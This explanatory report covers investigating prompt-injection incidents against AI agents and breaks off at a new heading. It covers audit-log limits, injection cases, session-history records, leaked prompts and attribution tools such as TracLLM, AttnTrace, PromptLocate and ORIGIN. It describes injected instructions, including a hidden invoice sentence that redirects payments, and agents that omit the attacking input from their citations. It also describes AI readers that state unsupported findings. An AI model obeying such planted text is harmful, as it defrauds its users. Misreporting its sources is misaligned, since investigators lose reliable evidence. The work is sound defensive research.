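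Audit logs have other limits. Even when this log works, it records the event as a Copilot interaction, so an investigator who searches only for ordinary file access will miss it. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* gives two reasons to keep sensitive content out of such a log. Administrators could otherwise read colleagues' private material, and an attacker who took over an administrator's account could steal the company's secrets. For AI applications from other companies, Microsoft keeps audit records for 180 days, so they will be gone if an attack is discovered seven months later.

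Some companies also never receive the records they think they are collecting. *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026), from the security training organisation SANS, warns that Copilot activity silently disappears from a security team's data if the subscription to one category of audit records lapses.

### Which incidents become case reports

These cases can't show how common prompt injection is or how often it succeeds, because of how they became known. Researchers built EchoLeak and ShadowLeak. The other two incidents were hard to miss because Alibaba Cloud's text replaced answers that the developer was waiting for, and Cline's intruder published a release that anyone could inspect. If a criminal used something like EchoLeak to take a single file, the victim would have almost nothing to notice. None of the accounts describes a company discovering an attack by reviewing its own session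 histories. That may be because few companies review them or because there was little to find.

Incident databases also list flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, so they don't solve this problem. For example, the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards includes an entry on ShadowLeak, *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025).

Many of the people who write these reports also sell defences. Radware recommends continuous monitoring of agents and, in the same article, invites readers to try its product for protecting them. Pistachio was developing a product when it came across the audit fault. The findings can still be true, and the changes OpenAI and Microsoft made to their products are good evidence that the flaws existed. The commercial interest is more likely to influence which flaws researchers look for and how they describe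 them. For example, Radware reported a perfect success rate for an email that its researchers had refined through many failures, so the rate is a poor guide to how well an average attack would work.

Companies that suffer an attack have an incentive to play it down. One release of Cline installed OpenClaw, an AI agent, on the computers of people who hadn't asked for it. Cline maintains that it delivered no malicious code, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but OSV lists the release as malicious.

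### What "no evidence of exploitation" means

Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft had no evidence of anyone using EchoLeak in a real attack. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports a stronger claim by the company, that bad actors did not access sensitive user data. Microsoft may have been able to establish this, because it ran both Copilot and the Teams service and could have searched for suspicious image requests. But Reddy and Gujral do not describe any such search, and customers could not have repeated it with their own records.

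A search that finds no sign of an attack is stronger evidence that none happened if the records were likely to reveal one. Suppose an investigator believes there is a 10% chance that someone used a flaw against a particular company. If the records would reveal nine out of ten such attacks, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If they would reveal only one in ten, the chance falls to about 9%. If nobody kept the relevant records, it stays at 10%, however thorough the search.

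A company that announces it has found no evidence of an attack should explain what it searched and whether an attack would have shown up there. "We checked every outgoing request since January" is useful. "We are not aware of any affected customers" may mean only that no customer has complained, and a victim of EchoLeak or ShadowLeak would have had little reason to complain.

Cline explained what it had searched but still reached the wrong conclusion. After Khan passed on the anonymous claim about working credentials, Cline said in an 11 February reply, which Khan published, that it had revoked all its old tokens and checked its releases since 21 December. It found that all 41 versions on npm matched the source code and concluded that users did not need to do anything.

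The check of releases seems to have been sound, since a later and longer audit also found nothing unauthorised from that period. But the check could not rule out that somebody had stolen a token and not yet published anything with it. Cline had deleted the wrong token. To confirm that the old ones were gone, it had looked at a management page on npm, which listed no active tokens. The exposed token did not appear on that page, and six days after the all-clear somebody used it to publish version 2.3.0.

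## What a session history must preserve

The building firm learned of the redirected invoice from its supplier. Microsoft warns, in advice on responding to AI incidents, that many organisations have not set up their AI systems to record signs of trouble, so their security teams may first hear about an incident from customers or social media. By then an investigator can use only what the application has stored.

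### The records and what they show

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* in 2025. The framework lists twelve fields to log, including the time, the account, the prompt, the reply, the model's version, the documents retrieved, the tool calls and a session identifier. Elsewhere it adds the operator's instructions, with a version history. The table combines these with the other records needed for the invoice case.

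| Record | What an investigator can learn from it | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions, with their version | What the assistant was supposed to do that day | Whether the operator had told it to update supplier files from invoices |
| Prompts, with role, account and time | Who asked for what, and when | The clerk asked for a payment and did not mention a new account |
| Retrieved content, as the model received it | Whether malicious text reached the model, and in which document | The hidden sentence |
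| The model's raw output, including the full arguments of each tool call | What the model tried to do | The account number it entered |
| Tool results | Whether each attempt succeeded | The change and the payment both went through |
| Writes to memory and other stored data, with old and new values | Which later sessions the attack could affect | The supplier's real account number, and the session that replaced it |
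| Model name, version and settings | Which model to test | Whether the provider had updated the model since the last invoice |
| Identifiers for the session, each record and each source | Which records belong together | The email that brought the PDF, and the payment that followed |

A session history should preserve both the original version of any retrieved file, for its hash and origin, and the extracted text, to establish what the model received. If the log holds only the name of a PDF, an investigator who opens the file may see an ordinary invoice. The hidden sentence shows up in the extracted text, but a different extraction program might have dropped it. The application may also cut a long document short, so a sentence on the last page never reaches the model. For a web page, the address alone is even less useful, because the owner can change the page afterwards.

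Tool arguments matter for a similar reason. An entry such as "supplier file updated" would show that the file changed, but not that a new account number went in. CoSAI also recommends collecting logs from the systems the assistant calls, such as databases and web servers. In the invoice case, the payment system's own log would confirm where the money went even if the assistant's records were incomplete. Without a shared identifier, the investigator has to match the two sets of records by time and amount, which is harder on a day with two hundred payments.

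The twelve fields in CoSAI's framework do not include writes to memory, although analysts in one of its sample response plans work from a snapshot of the agent's memory. CoSAI does ask operators to track which user inputs end up in training data, since injected text could otherwise influence a later version of the model.

A security team can also destroy this evidence while trying to stop an attack. For an assistant with memory, CoSAI's suggested emergency measures include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. Either step could remove the injected text and the proof that it was there, so CoSAI tells teams to make forensic copies first.

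### Why a replay cannot replace the raw output

If the firm had kept the instructions, the prompt and the PDF but not the model's output, it could try to recover the output by rerunning the session. CoSAI advises against relying on this because a model will not generally produce exactly the same output from the same input.

Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*. They had saved several hundred runs of AI agents working for a simulated bank, including some runs in which the agents were under attack. In one pilot experiment, they took a run in which an agent had done something unauthorised and repeated it twice unchanged and twice with a suspected source of the action removed. The unauthorised action did not recur in any of the four repeats. The agents ran with the randomness setting at zero, but that doesn't guarantee identical output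 from a model hosted by a provider.

Someone who had only the repeats would have concluded that nothing happened. Even an injection with a 60% success rate fails twice in a row 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

A session's environment also changes. The provider may have withdrawn the model. In the invoice case, the supplier's file already holds the thief's account number, so the assistant might find nothing to change in a replay. Repeated replays can still help test which text caused an action if the original output survives for comparison.

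### An audit of what AI readers conclude from incomplete records

Before each tool call, some agents write a short account of what they are about to do and cite the inputs they are relying on with labels such as "in-3". An investigator can interpret these labels only with a table that links each one to a particular record. Yun and colleagues tested what happens when that table is missing.

The researchers used saved runs from the banking part of AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection. Three models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) had carried out tasks such as paying bills, using eleven tools and fictitious accounts. The researchers took 96 runs, half with no attack and half with a basic injected instruction, regardless of whether the attack had worked. In 64 of these runs, they could use a fixed rule to pick out one action and one value in it, such as the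 account number a payment went to.

Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then read the records as an investigator might. For each case, they had to report whether the value appeared in the user's genuine request, which earlier outside records contained it, and which of those records the agent had cited. They could also reply that the evidence was insufficient.

The correct answer about citations follows from a simple formula. Let *H* be the set of earlier outside records that contain the value, *B* the labels that the agent cited, and *m* the table that turns labels into records. The answer is then

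*J* = *H* ∩ *m*(*B*),

meaning the records that both contain the value and appear among the agent's citations. A reader who has *H* and *B* but not *m* usually can't work out *J*. There are exceptions. In 18 of the 64 cases the agent had left no citation field, which the reader could simply report. In another 18 the correct answer was that no record qualified, and the reader could establish that without the table. The remaining 28 cases required it.

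#### The bank transfer

In one of those 28 cases, the agent opens a file containing a bill. The log stores the result, which includes the recipient's account number, as "act-01.result". In its next action, the agent makes a payment to that number and cites a single input, "in-3".

Without the table, a reader can establish that the account number appeared in the bill before the payment, but not whether the citation "in-3" refers to the bill. The citation could instead refer to the user's own request, which the researchers had withheld and which might have contained the same number.

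The table has a row linking "in-3" to "act-01.result", so a reader can state as fact that the agent cited the bill.

With and without the table, Sonnet gave the same answer, that the agent had cited the bill. The table supported this answer, but without it the answer was a guess that happened to be right. The researchers knew the guess was correct only because they had the complete records. An investigator with the incomplete set couldn't check it, and if a colleague or a court asked how they knew that the agent relied on the bill, they could say only that it seemed likely.

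Even the supported finding establishes only what the agent stated as its source, which may differ from what caused the payment. Tracing the cause requires other methods, such as context attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to an output.

#### Results with and without the table

The next table covers the 28 cases that required the link between label and record. An unsupported claim is a definite answer that the supplied evidence did not justify.

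| Reader | Link between label and record | Correctly declined to answer | Supported answers | Unsupported claims | Unsupported claims that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Withheld | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Supplied | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet | Withheld | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Supplied | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |

Sonnet made unsupported claims in 26 of the 28 cases, and 22 of those claims were right. It found every earlier record containing the value in all 64 cases, so it was not generally reading carelessly. It went wrong at the step where it had no evidence. An investigator who accepted all 26 claims would have been wrong about four and unable to tell which ones.

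Across all 64 cases, the table modestly increased the number of readers' answers about citations that matched the complete records, from 43 to 49 for Luna and from 46 to 49 for Sonnet. It had a larger effect on the number of answers that the evidence justified, including justified refusals to answer, which rose from 38 to 49 for Luna and from 26 to 49 for Sonnet. Much of the table's benefit therefore came from replacing lucky guesses with findings that somebody else could check.

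Without the table, both readers gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases, so asking a second model would not have exposed those guesses. The researchers also replaced labels like "in-3" with random strings, which don't reveal the order of the inputs. Luna's unsupported claims in the 28 cases fell from 21 to 14, but Sonnet's stayed at 26.

A short conventional program did better than either AI reader. It searched for the exact value, looked up labels in the table if there was one, and answered or declined correctly in every case. Even with the full table, the two AI readers got 15 of the 64 citation answers wrong, often by adding a record that did not belong. For questions that only require matching and lookup, an investigator should use a program, or at least check the AI reader's answer with one.

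#### The agent's own account as evidence

Yun and colleagues also found that adding the agent's explanation and citations to the bare tool log did not help either reader locate the value. Luna located it correctly in 60 cases with the log alone and 55 with the additions, and Sonnet in 64 and 63. With the log alone, neither reader made unsupported claims about citations, and both correctly answered that they couldn't tell. With the additions, Luna made 27 such claims and Sonnet made 28.

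An agent's citations can also omit the input that carried the attack. In a separate set of 54 attacked runs, four contained an unauthorised action that qualified for the researchers' analysis. In all four, the agent did not cite the input carrying the attack for that action, although two of the agents had cited it earlier. If the assistant in the invoice case had kept a list of its citations, the PDF's absence from the list would not have ruled it out as the source of the attack.

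The researchers recommend keeping the original tool calls and results in order, the user's genuine request, the agent's account (marked as model-generated) and the table of labels. Anyone who exports part of a history for an investigator should state in the export what it leaves out. The table holds only labels and locations, so it takes little space and reveals little about anybody. But if the application doesn't save the table at the time, the link between a label and its location stays unresolved.

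All 64 of the study's cases come from 13 tasks in one simulated bank, and each reader answered once per case and condition. Both readers ran with extended reasoning turned off and might do better with it on. The study removed the table deliberately, so its results don't show how often real systems lose it. It also didn't test human investigators, who might guess just as readily. With each task weighted equally, the table raised justified citation answers by an estimated 32 percentage points for Sonnet (interval 15 to 51) and 14 for Luna (interval 0.3 to 30). The table fairly clearly helped Sonnet, but the size of the effect is uncertain for both readers.

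#### Precautions for AI tools that read evidence

An AI tool that reads the evidence can itself be injected, because some of the evidence is text the attacker wrote. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) points out that the possible damage depends on the tool's permissions. A tool with read-only access can only reach wrong conclusions, while one that can write files or use the network can also act on the examiner's computer. The investigator should therefore give the tool a working copy of the evidence, read-only access and no network connection, and check its conclusions against the original records. CoSAI also recommends an isolated environment.

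### The cost of keeping prompts

The full session history that an investigator wants includes everything that staff and customers have typed into the assistant and the documents it opened. People put medical details, passwords and complaints about their managers into prompts. The building firm's archive would hold every supplier's bank details.

Microsoft notes that developers build AI systems with strong privacy defaults, such as minimal logging, short retention and anonymised inputs. These leave investigators with less evidence for reconstructing what the model showed a user, which data it used and how the attack worked. Microsoft recommends deciding how to balance privacy against investigators' needs before an incident, because the decision is no easier during one. CoSAI similarly advises setting retention goals when designing a system, because storage is limited and operators will have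 to delete something.

In the invoice case, nobody noticed the theft for five weeks. A firm that deleted its session histories after 30 days would have lost the relevant one five days before the supplier called. It would still have the altered supplier file, the payment and perhaps the email, but no record that the assistant had read the hidden sentence before changing the account.

Redaction is one compromise. Software removes names, addresses, account numbers and similar details from the stored text, but an investigator can still read an injected instruction and search for others like it. However, the software cannot predict which details will turn out to be evidence. A rule that removes bank account numbers would protect the suppliers but also delete the thief's account number, which is probably the best indicator in the case.

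The firm could instead replace each account number with a code calculated from the number and a secret key, so that the same number always gets the same code. The investigator could then see that the account changed during the session and find the new account's code in other sessions, without seeing anyone's bank details. Whoever holds the key could check whether a suspected number appears in the archive.

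**Hashing** goes further by discarding the text of each prompt and storing only a hash, along with the time, account and model. An investigator who later obtains a malicious prompt from another source can check whether the archive has a hash of exactly the same text. Reworded versions will not match, and nobody can read the original prompt to find out what instructions it contained.

This loss grows over time because investigators often learn what to look for only after an attack. Suppose researchers publish a signature for hidden invoice instructions next spring. A firm could run it over the past year's sessions only if it had stored their text rather than just hashes. Grouping prompts by similar meaning, which can help link attacks across sessions, also requires the text or something computed from it before deletion.

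Hashing doesn't fully protect privacy either. Anyone who obtains the hash of a short or predictable text can recover the text by hashing every possibility until one matches. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, which an ordinary computer can try within minutes. Hashing with a key prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

Hashes are more useful alongside the text than in place of it. A hash stored separately when the session ends can later show that nobody has altered the record. The firm could keep the full text encrypted for a few months, with access limited to named investigators, and keep a redacted version for longer. How long to keep the full text depends on how quickly the firm usually discovers fraud, but a month is too short for invoices due in 14 days.

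### The canary-token study of leaked prompts

Prompts can leak, and an experiment published in November 2026 gives some idea of how. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos planted decoys, called canary tokens, in prompts and waited for someone to use them.

*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. Each prompt contained its own web links and login keys, including keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service. No one had a legitimate reason to use the keys. If someone tried to log in with one, the researchers could identify which prompt somebody had read (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026).

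Dragos found attackers stealing data from three inference providers, companies that run AI models for others. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained about two hundred Amazon keys, and the attackers tried some of them within hours. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly also copied requests that real customers sent to the same providers.

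Some leaks required no break-in. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), the Chinese-language version of the same news digest, describes a marketplace where the cheapest seller handles each request. Sellers could read and keep customers' prompts by turning on request logging.

Many of the affected customers would have had reason to think that nobody was keeping their prompts. In two of the three breaches, some of the stolen requests used Zero Data Retention, a setting under which providers do not routinely store prompts and replies after processing. The setting controls what the provider stores, so it can't stop an intruder from copying requests as they arrive, a limit Moore also points out.

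A provider's own security monitoring can also complicate an investigation. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, acknowledged on 24 November that its monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including requests marked for Zero Data Retention, stored them in security logs and automatically visited some of them. MiniMax turned the system off for the routes it had identified and deleted the stored addresses. It said that, apart from those visits, it found no disclosure of prompts or replies to third parties in the requests it checked.

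This case also shows that a visit to a planted link is weaker evidence than the use of a planted key. A security scanner may open a link automatically to check whether it is dangerous, whereas someone who tries to log in with a key probably took it to use it. Neither event identifies who read the text, because a request may pass through several companies before it reaches the model, and each can see the full text. The method also misses anyone who copies prompts without touching the decoys, so three breaches is a minimum.

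Dragos sells security products, but other companies' actions support its main findings. OpenRouter, which forwards customers' requests to many inference providers, dropped three of them, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It also withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints (each is one model at one provider), some as a precaution. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

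Two other disclosures from the same month concern text that companies had kept. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the inference provider Together AI had stored samples of customers' prompts for testing. An AI coding agent then published a credential that gave access to the samples, and an outsider downloaded them. They included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who retrieved the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents. Logs contained two customers' access keys. The intruder could also have watched live requests on the server, so shorter retention would have reduced the loss but not prevented it.

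In attacks like EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, the provider held the best evidence of what the model did. A customer who uses Zero Data Retention tells the provider to store nothing, so the customer can't expect to obtain that evidence later and has to keep its own record of the session wherever the product allows it. The customer's archive then holds everything in one place, where a thief could steal it.

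Keeping passwords and access keys out of prompts limits what such a thief would gain. Dragos also advises developers to plant canary credentials in the content they send to AI services, and to treat any use of one as an incident. The building firm could likewise store a decoy key among its archived session histories to alert it if someone copied the files and tried the key.

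## Experiments on tracing a harmful action to the injected text

An investigator can test whether the hidden sentence in the invoice caused the change of account by deleting the sentence, leaving the rest of the model's input unchanged, and running the model again from just before the change.

Identical runs can differ, so the investigator needs to run each version several times. For example, if the assistant changes the account in 60% of runs with the sentence, and the sentence has no effect, five runs without it would all leave the account unchanged only about 1% of the time. An investigator with access to the model's internal calculations can use a more sensitive test. They compute the probability that the model assigns to the output it actually produced, then measure how far that probability falls when they delete the sentence.

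An agent may have read hundreds of passages before it acted, so investigators often don't suspect a particular sentence. In the simplest form of context attribution, they delete each passage in turn and rank the passages by how much each deletion affects the agent's action.

### Why deleting one passage at a time can fail

Suppose the thief put the same sentence in the PDF (passage A) and in the covering email (passage B). Passage C contains the payment terms. Either A or B is enough to make the assistant change the account, so if the investigator deletes only one of them, the assistant still changes it. Deleting C doesn't prevent the change either. All three passages score zero, so the test can't distinguish the injected text from the payment terms.

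Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in *TracLLM*. They planted the same instruction in five places in each of several hundred long documents, split the documents into 100-word passages, and used deletion to pick the five most influential passages in each document. Only 17–21% of the selected passages contained injected text.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with duplicates. Instead of deleting a passage from the full input, the investigator starts with no passages and adds them one at a time. A passage's effect is the increase in the probability of the harmful output at the moment it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of that effect over every possible order:

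φ(A) = average over all orders of [*v*(*S* with A) − *v*(*S*)],

where *S* is the set of passages already present when A joins, and *v*(*S*) is the probability of the harmful output given only those passages. In this example *v* is 1 if *S* contains A or B, and 0 otherwise.

| Order of adding | Effect of A | Effect of B | Effect of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
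| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Whichever copy of the sentence is added first gets all the credit. Each copy is added first in half the orders, so the two copies split the credit equally, and the payment terms get none.

Shapley values don't show how the passages worked together. Suppose instead that A contains only the new account number and B contains only the instruction to use it, so the model needs both. Whichever is added second now gets the credit, and the averages are again ½, ½ and 0. Deletion distinguishes the two cases, because deleting either passage stops the change only when the model needs both. An investigator can therefore use Shapley values to find the passages that may have caused the change, and deletion to work out how they combined.

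Testing every order of the passages is impractical when there are many of them. Three passages have six possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million, so researchers sample a few at random. Even that is slow when the input is long. For stories averaging 18,400 words, sampling twenty orders took Wang and colleagues about 71 minutes per output.

### TracLLM: narrowing the search by groups

TracLLM saves time by scoring groups of passages. Suppose the model read 200 passages and the investigator wants the five most influential. TracLLM splits them into eight groups of 25 and estimates a Shapley value for each group. It keeps the five groups with the highest scores, cuts each in half, and scores the ten new groups. It repeats this until five single passages remain, which takes six rounds of scoring with at most ten groups in each.

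Two adjustments make the scores more accurate. TracLLM averages only the largest fifth of a group's effects, because a group often has no effect when another copy of the injection is already present. In the example above, this would raise A and B from ½ to 1 and leave C at zero. TracLLM also scores each group by deleting it and by giving it to the model on its own, then uses the highest of the three scores.

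TracLLM uses the probability that the model assigns to the recorded output. Companies that sell access to closed models may not supply this probability, so for those models TracLLM instead compares the wording of new outputs with the original.

Wang and colleagues ran their main tests of TracLLM on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with 100 documents from each of three collections: stories, meeting transcripts and Wikipedia passages. Each injected instruction told the model to give a false answer to a question. They measured precision, the share of returned passages that contained injected text, and recall, the share of passages with injected text that TracLLM returned. Precision was 94–98% and recall 77–84%. Recall could not have reached 100%, because TracLLM returned only five passages, and more than five could contain injected text when an instruction straddled two passages. Each case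 took 6 to 11 minutes on a server with four high-end graphics processors.

TracLLM returns five passages regardless of how many contain the injected instruction. When the researchers planted the instruction only once, recall rose to 93% but precision fell to 24%, so about four of the five passages were unrelated to the attack. An investigator would have to read all five and delete them one by one to find out which caused the harmful action.

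Researchers can also check the whole list of returned passages by deleting them. In one test with three copies of the injected instruction, the attack worked on 77% of the Wikipedia documents before the researchers deleted the five passages that TracLLM returned, and on 3% afterward.

The researchers also proved that TracLLM with exact Shapley values finds every responsible passage if the list is long enough to hold them all and either any one of them is enough to produce the output or the model needs all of them. Real sessions can fail to meet these conditions, for example when one passage is enough on its own but two others are also enough together.

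A passage with a high score isn't necessarily malicious. Wang and colleagues also used TracLLM to find the Reddit joke that led Google's AI search summaries to recommend glue on pizza. In the invoice case, the highest-scoring passage could be the supplier's own notice of a new bank account.

### AttnTrace: reading the model's attention

As a language model produces each token, it gives every earlier token an attention weight, which sets how much that token contributes to the calculation. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) used these weights to find the passage responsible for a recorded output. They gave the model the passages followed by that output, then averaged the attention weights from the output to each token in the passages.

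Averaging the attention weights over each passage worked only moderately well, because most of the attention goes to a few tokens, often punctuation marks, and the weights on the rest are noisy. AttnTrace therefore scores a passage by its five highest-weighted tokens.

Duplicates are a problem here too, because two copies of an injection split the attention between them. AttnTrace addresses this by repeating the calculation on 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages. If A and B are copies, A appears in about twelve samples, and in about seven of those B is absent and can't draw attention away from A.

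The table compares the methods on the same documents, with the instruction planted five times in each.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one passage at a time | 17–21% | 13–18% | 182–464 |
| Giving the model each passage alone | 94–98% | 77–83% | 4–5 |
| Shapley values from five random orders | 68–79% | 55–63% | 418–1,043 |
| TracLLM | 94–98% | 77–84% | 359–645 |
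| AttnTrace | 96–99% | 78–85% | 19–44 |

Giving the model each passage alone nearly matches TracLLM in a hundredth of the time here because every planted copy is sufficient by itself. *TracLLM* also tested instructions divided between two passages. In that test, giving the model each passage alone found only 14% of the responsible passages, while TracLLM found 95%. AttnTrace did about as well as TracLLM on divided instructions.

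AttnTrace needs the model's attention weights, which are available only for open models. For a closed model, an investigator can give the same passages and the recorded output to an open model and use that model's attention weights instead. The researchers tried this with outputs from GPT-5, using Llama 3.1 8B as the substitute. The injected instruction succeeded against GPT-5 in 60% of cases before they deleted the five passages that AttnTrace picked, and in none afterward. The deletion test matters because attention in one model is only indirect evidence of what influenced another.

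AttnTrace was tested on a real academic paper whose authors had hidden an instruction telling AI reviewers to praise it. GPT-4o-mini wrote a review that strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace searched the 18,350-word paper in 36 seconds and ranked the passage with the hidden instruction first. This is good evidence that the instruction influenced the review, but the paper might have earned a favourable review without it. To check, a journal editor would need to delete the instruction and generate several new reviews.

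Wang and colleagues then attacked their own method, AttnTrace. With full access to the model, they ran an automated search for wording that would produce a false answer while drawing little of the model's attention. Whenever an attack succeeded, AttnTrace still ranked the injected passage first. Wording optimised only for low attention often failed to produce the false answer. The test covered one small model with a single injected passage, so it doesn't rule out a better attack.

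Splitting an instruction into four scattered fragments reduced AttnTrace's accuracy more. Its five picks included 77–87% of the fragments. Ten picks included 88–98%, but more than half of them were not part of the injected instruction. The researchers had to remove the user's own instruction for this test because current models mostly resist such attacks when it is present.

### PromptLocate: finding the words without the output

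*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches for text that reads like an injected prompt, without using any record of what the model did. An investigator can run it with only small open models and doesn't need access to the model under attack.

It works in three steps:

1. It cuts the text into segments, placing a boundary at the end of each sentence and wherever two neighbouring words have very different embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning).
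2. It looks for instructions with a detector, a language model that receives an order to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the text distracts the detector from repeating the key, the text probably contains an instruction. PromptLocate finds the shortest opening stretch of the document that has this effect and marks its last segment. It then sets that segment aside and repeats the search until the remaining text appears clean.
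3. It looks for material that came with the instruction, such as an account number. It examines the segments after a marked instruction and asks whether they make the text that follows harder for a small language model to predict. If so, they probably don't belong in the document, and PromptLocate marks them too.

The detector often misses an instruction spread over several segments if it checks each segment separately. Testing longer stretches of text gives it the context it needs, and a binary search keeps the number of checks small. With 64 segments, six checks are enough to find the first injected one.

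PromptLocate's word-level precision and recall were 95–100% on a benchmark of ordinary language tasks, with 4,900 contaminated texts for each of seven kinds of attack. Precision was 86–98% and recall was 73–96% on 949 poisoned tool results from AgentDojo, the test environment that Yun and colleagues used for their bank. Recall was lowest in a simulated Slack workspace, but deleting the marked words there still cut the attack's success rate from 92% to 5%. PromptLocate took about 11 seconds per text on a modest graphics processor.

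#### The planted product reviews

In a test closer to an investigation, Jia and colleagues took 30 products from a collection of Amazon reviews. For each product, they mixed seven genuine reviews with three planted ones, which together contained an instruction meant to make an AI describe the product as poor quality in its summary. They tried two wordings of the attack, which succeeded for 30% and 57% of the products.

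In the less successful attack, a standard detector run on each review separately missed 69% of the planted reviews and wrongly flagged 60% of the genuine ones, while PromptLocate missed 2% and wrongly flagged 1%. In the more successful attack, PromptLocate missed 4% of the planted reviews and flagged no genuine ones.

Each review belongs to a user account, so the shop would know which accounts to investigate. But PromptLocate doesn't examine the summary, so the shop would not know whether the reviews had changed it. It couldn't assume they had, because the less successful attack failed for 21 of the 30 products.

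#### Attackers who adapt, and longer documents

Jia and colleagues designed eight attacks to defeat particular steps of PromptLocate, for instance by blurring the boundaries between segments. PromptLocate still marked text that closely matched the injected text, with overlap scores of 0.86 to 0.96 out of 1.

The PromptLocate paper acknowledges that the method will struggle if the attacker adds false information but no instruction. If the thief had printed a different account number on the invoice, the text would have contained nothing unusual. TracLLM and AttnTrace could still identify the passage that influenced the payment. In tests with false statements planted in a knowledge base, AttnTrace's precision was 89–96% and TracLLM's was 78–89%.

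PromptLocate also had trouble with long documents. When the AttnTrace researchers ran it on texts of about 11,000 words, 93% of the text it marked was clean. They suspect its detector was not trained on long texts. Jia and colleagues found that three older attribution methods performed poorly on their own benchmark, which has much shorter texts.

Each team's method did best on that team's own tests, and Jinyuan Jia of Pennsylvania State University co-wrote all three papers. An independent comparison would therefore be valuable.

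### ORIGIN: tracing the incident through the source code

To prevent a second attack, a developer needs to know which part of the program let the injected text in. Finding the text doesn't always show this, because an application may load text from web pages, uploaded files, a database and earlier chats. In *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, Cai, Kim and Liu (2026) built a tool called ORIGIN to find the entry point, which they define as the function call that first brought in the malicious content. ORIGIN identifies the call by name, file and line number.

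The main example is GPT-Researcher, an open-source application that searches the web and a user's own documents and writes a report. A user complains that one report, on the price of Nvidia shares, contains false information. The application's log lists the research plan, the web pages visited and the requests to the language model. The analyst uses it to rule out that the model made the information up or that someone tampered with the web pages. The remaining explanation is a poisoned document in the user's knowledge base. But the log doesn't record individual function calls, so the analyst can't tell from it which call loaded the document.

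In the source code, the analyst finds 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside text. The log contains fixed phrases such as "Starting research for", so the analyst can find the code that prints them and discard any call that could not have led to that code. This leaves 1,518 calls. To check each one, the analyst must follow its variables back through the program to work out what it loads, and checking them all would take hours.

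#### The two-layer graph

ORIGIN builds a two-layer map of the program. The lower layer contains the program's variables, with a link wherever data can pass from one to another. The upper layer contains the functions, each linked to the variables it uses.

ORIGIN sorts the functions by purpose: receiving input, planning and acting, recalling stored information, or assembling the prompt for the model. It marks any others as unknown. Developers must first label a few functions that read or write external sources, such as web pages, or internal ones, such as memory. In the applications tested, 2% to 9% of functions needed a label. ORIGIN then applies fixed rules to the rest. For example, a function that only reads from an internal source is classed as recalling stored information.

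#### The analyst's queries

The analyst can now query by purpose instead of by variable name. In the GPT-Researcher case, the first query checks whether data can flow from functions that recall stored information to functions that assemble the prompt, and then to functions that act. It returns 30% of the variables in the graph.

The analyst looks through the relevant functions in this smaller graph, picks a likely starting variable and a likely end variable, and asks for every path between them. ORIGIN returns four paths, one of which matches the attack. That path runs through 19 functions and starts at the call that loads a document from the knowledge base.

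The developers can tell from this where the text came in, but not which document was poisoned, because the application never logged the file that the call loaded. They can log it in future, but somebody still has to search the documents to clean up after this incident.

#### Eight incidents in five applications

Cai and colleagues tested ORIGIN on eight incidents in five open-source applications, including two coding tools and a chat assistant. The malicious text arrived through web pages, documents, a chat message, a code file and a GitHub issue, among other routes. ORIGIN traced each incident to a single candidate entry point, which was correct in all eight cases. Five incidents took two queries and three took four. Building the graph took between 6 seconds and 2 minutes per application on one desktop processor, and the queries took less than a tenth of a second.

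Existing code-analysis tools did much worse, even when the researchers gave them the correct entry point and asked them only to confirm the path. Two failed on all eight incidents, and a third partly confirmed the path in one.

These results show that the approach can work, but the researchers analyzed applications they had already studied. An investigator new to an application might choose the wrong variables. ORIGIN also misidentified the purpose of some functions, with precision and recall of 70–88%.

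A larger limitation is that ORIGIN is meant for applications in which the programmers fixed the order of steps. Cai and colleagues believe that most existing applications work this way, but they exclude agents such as OpenClaw, in which the language model chooses its next step while it runs. The source code of such an agent shows every tool that the model could have called, but not which one brought in the malicious text. The assistant in the invoice case doesn't have fixed steps either, because its model chose for itself to open the PDF and edit the supplier's file.

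### Tracing agents that choose their own steps

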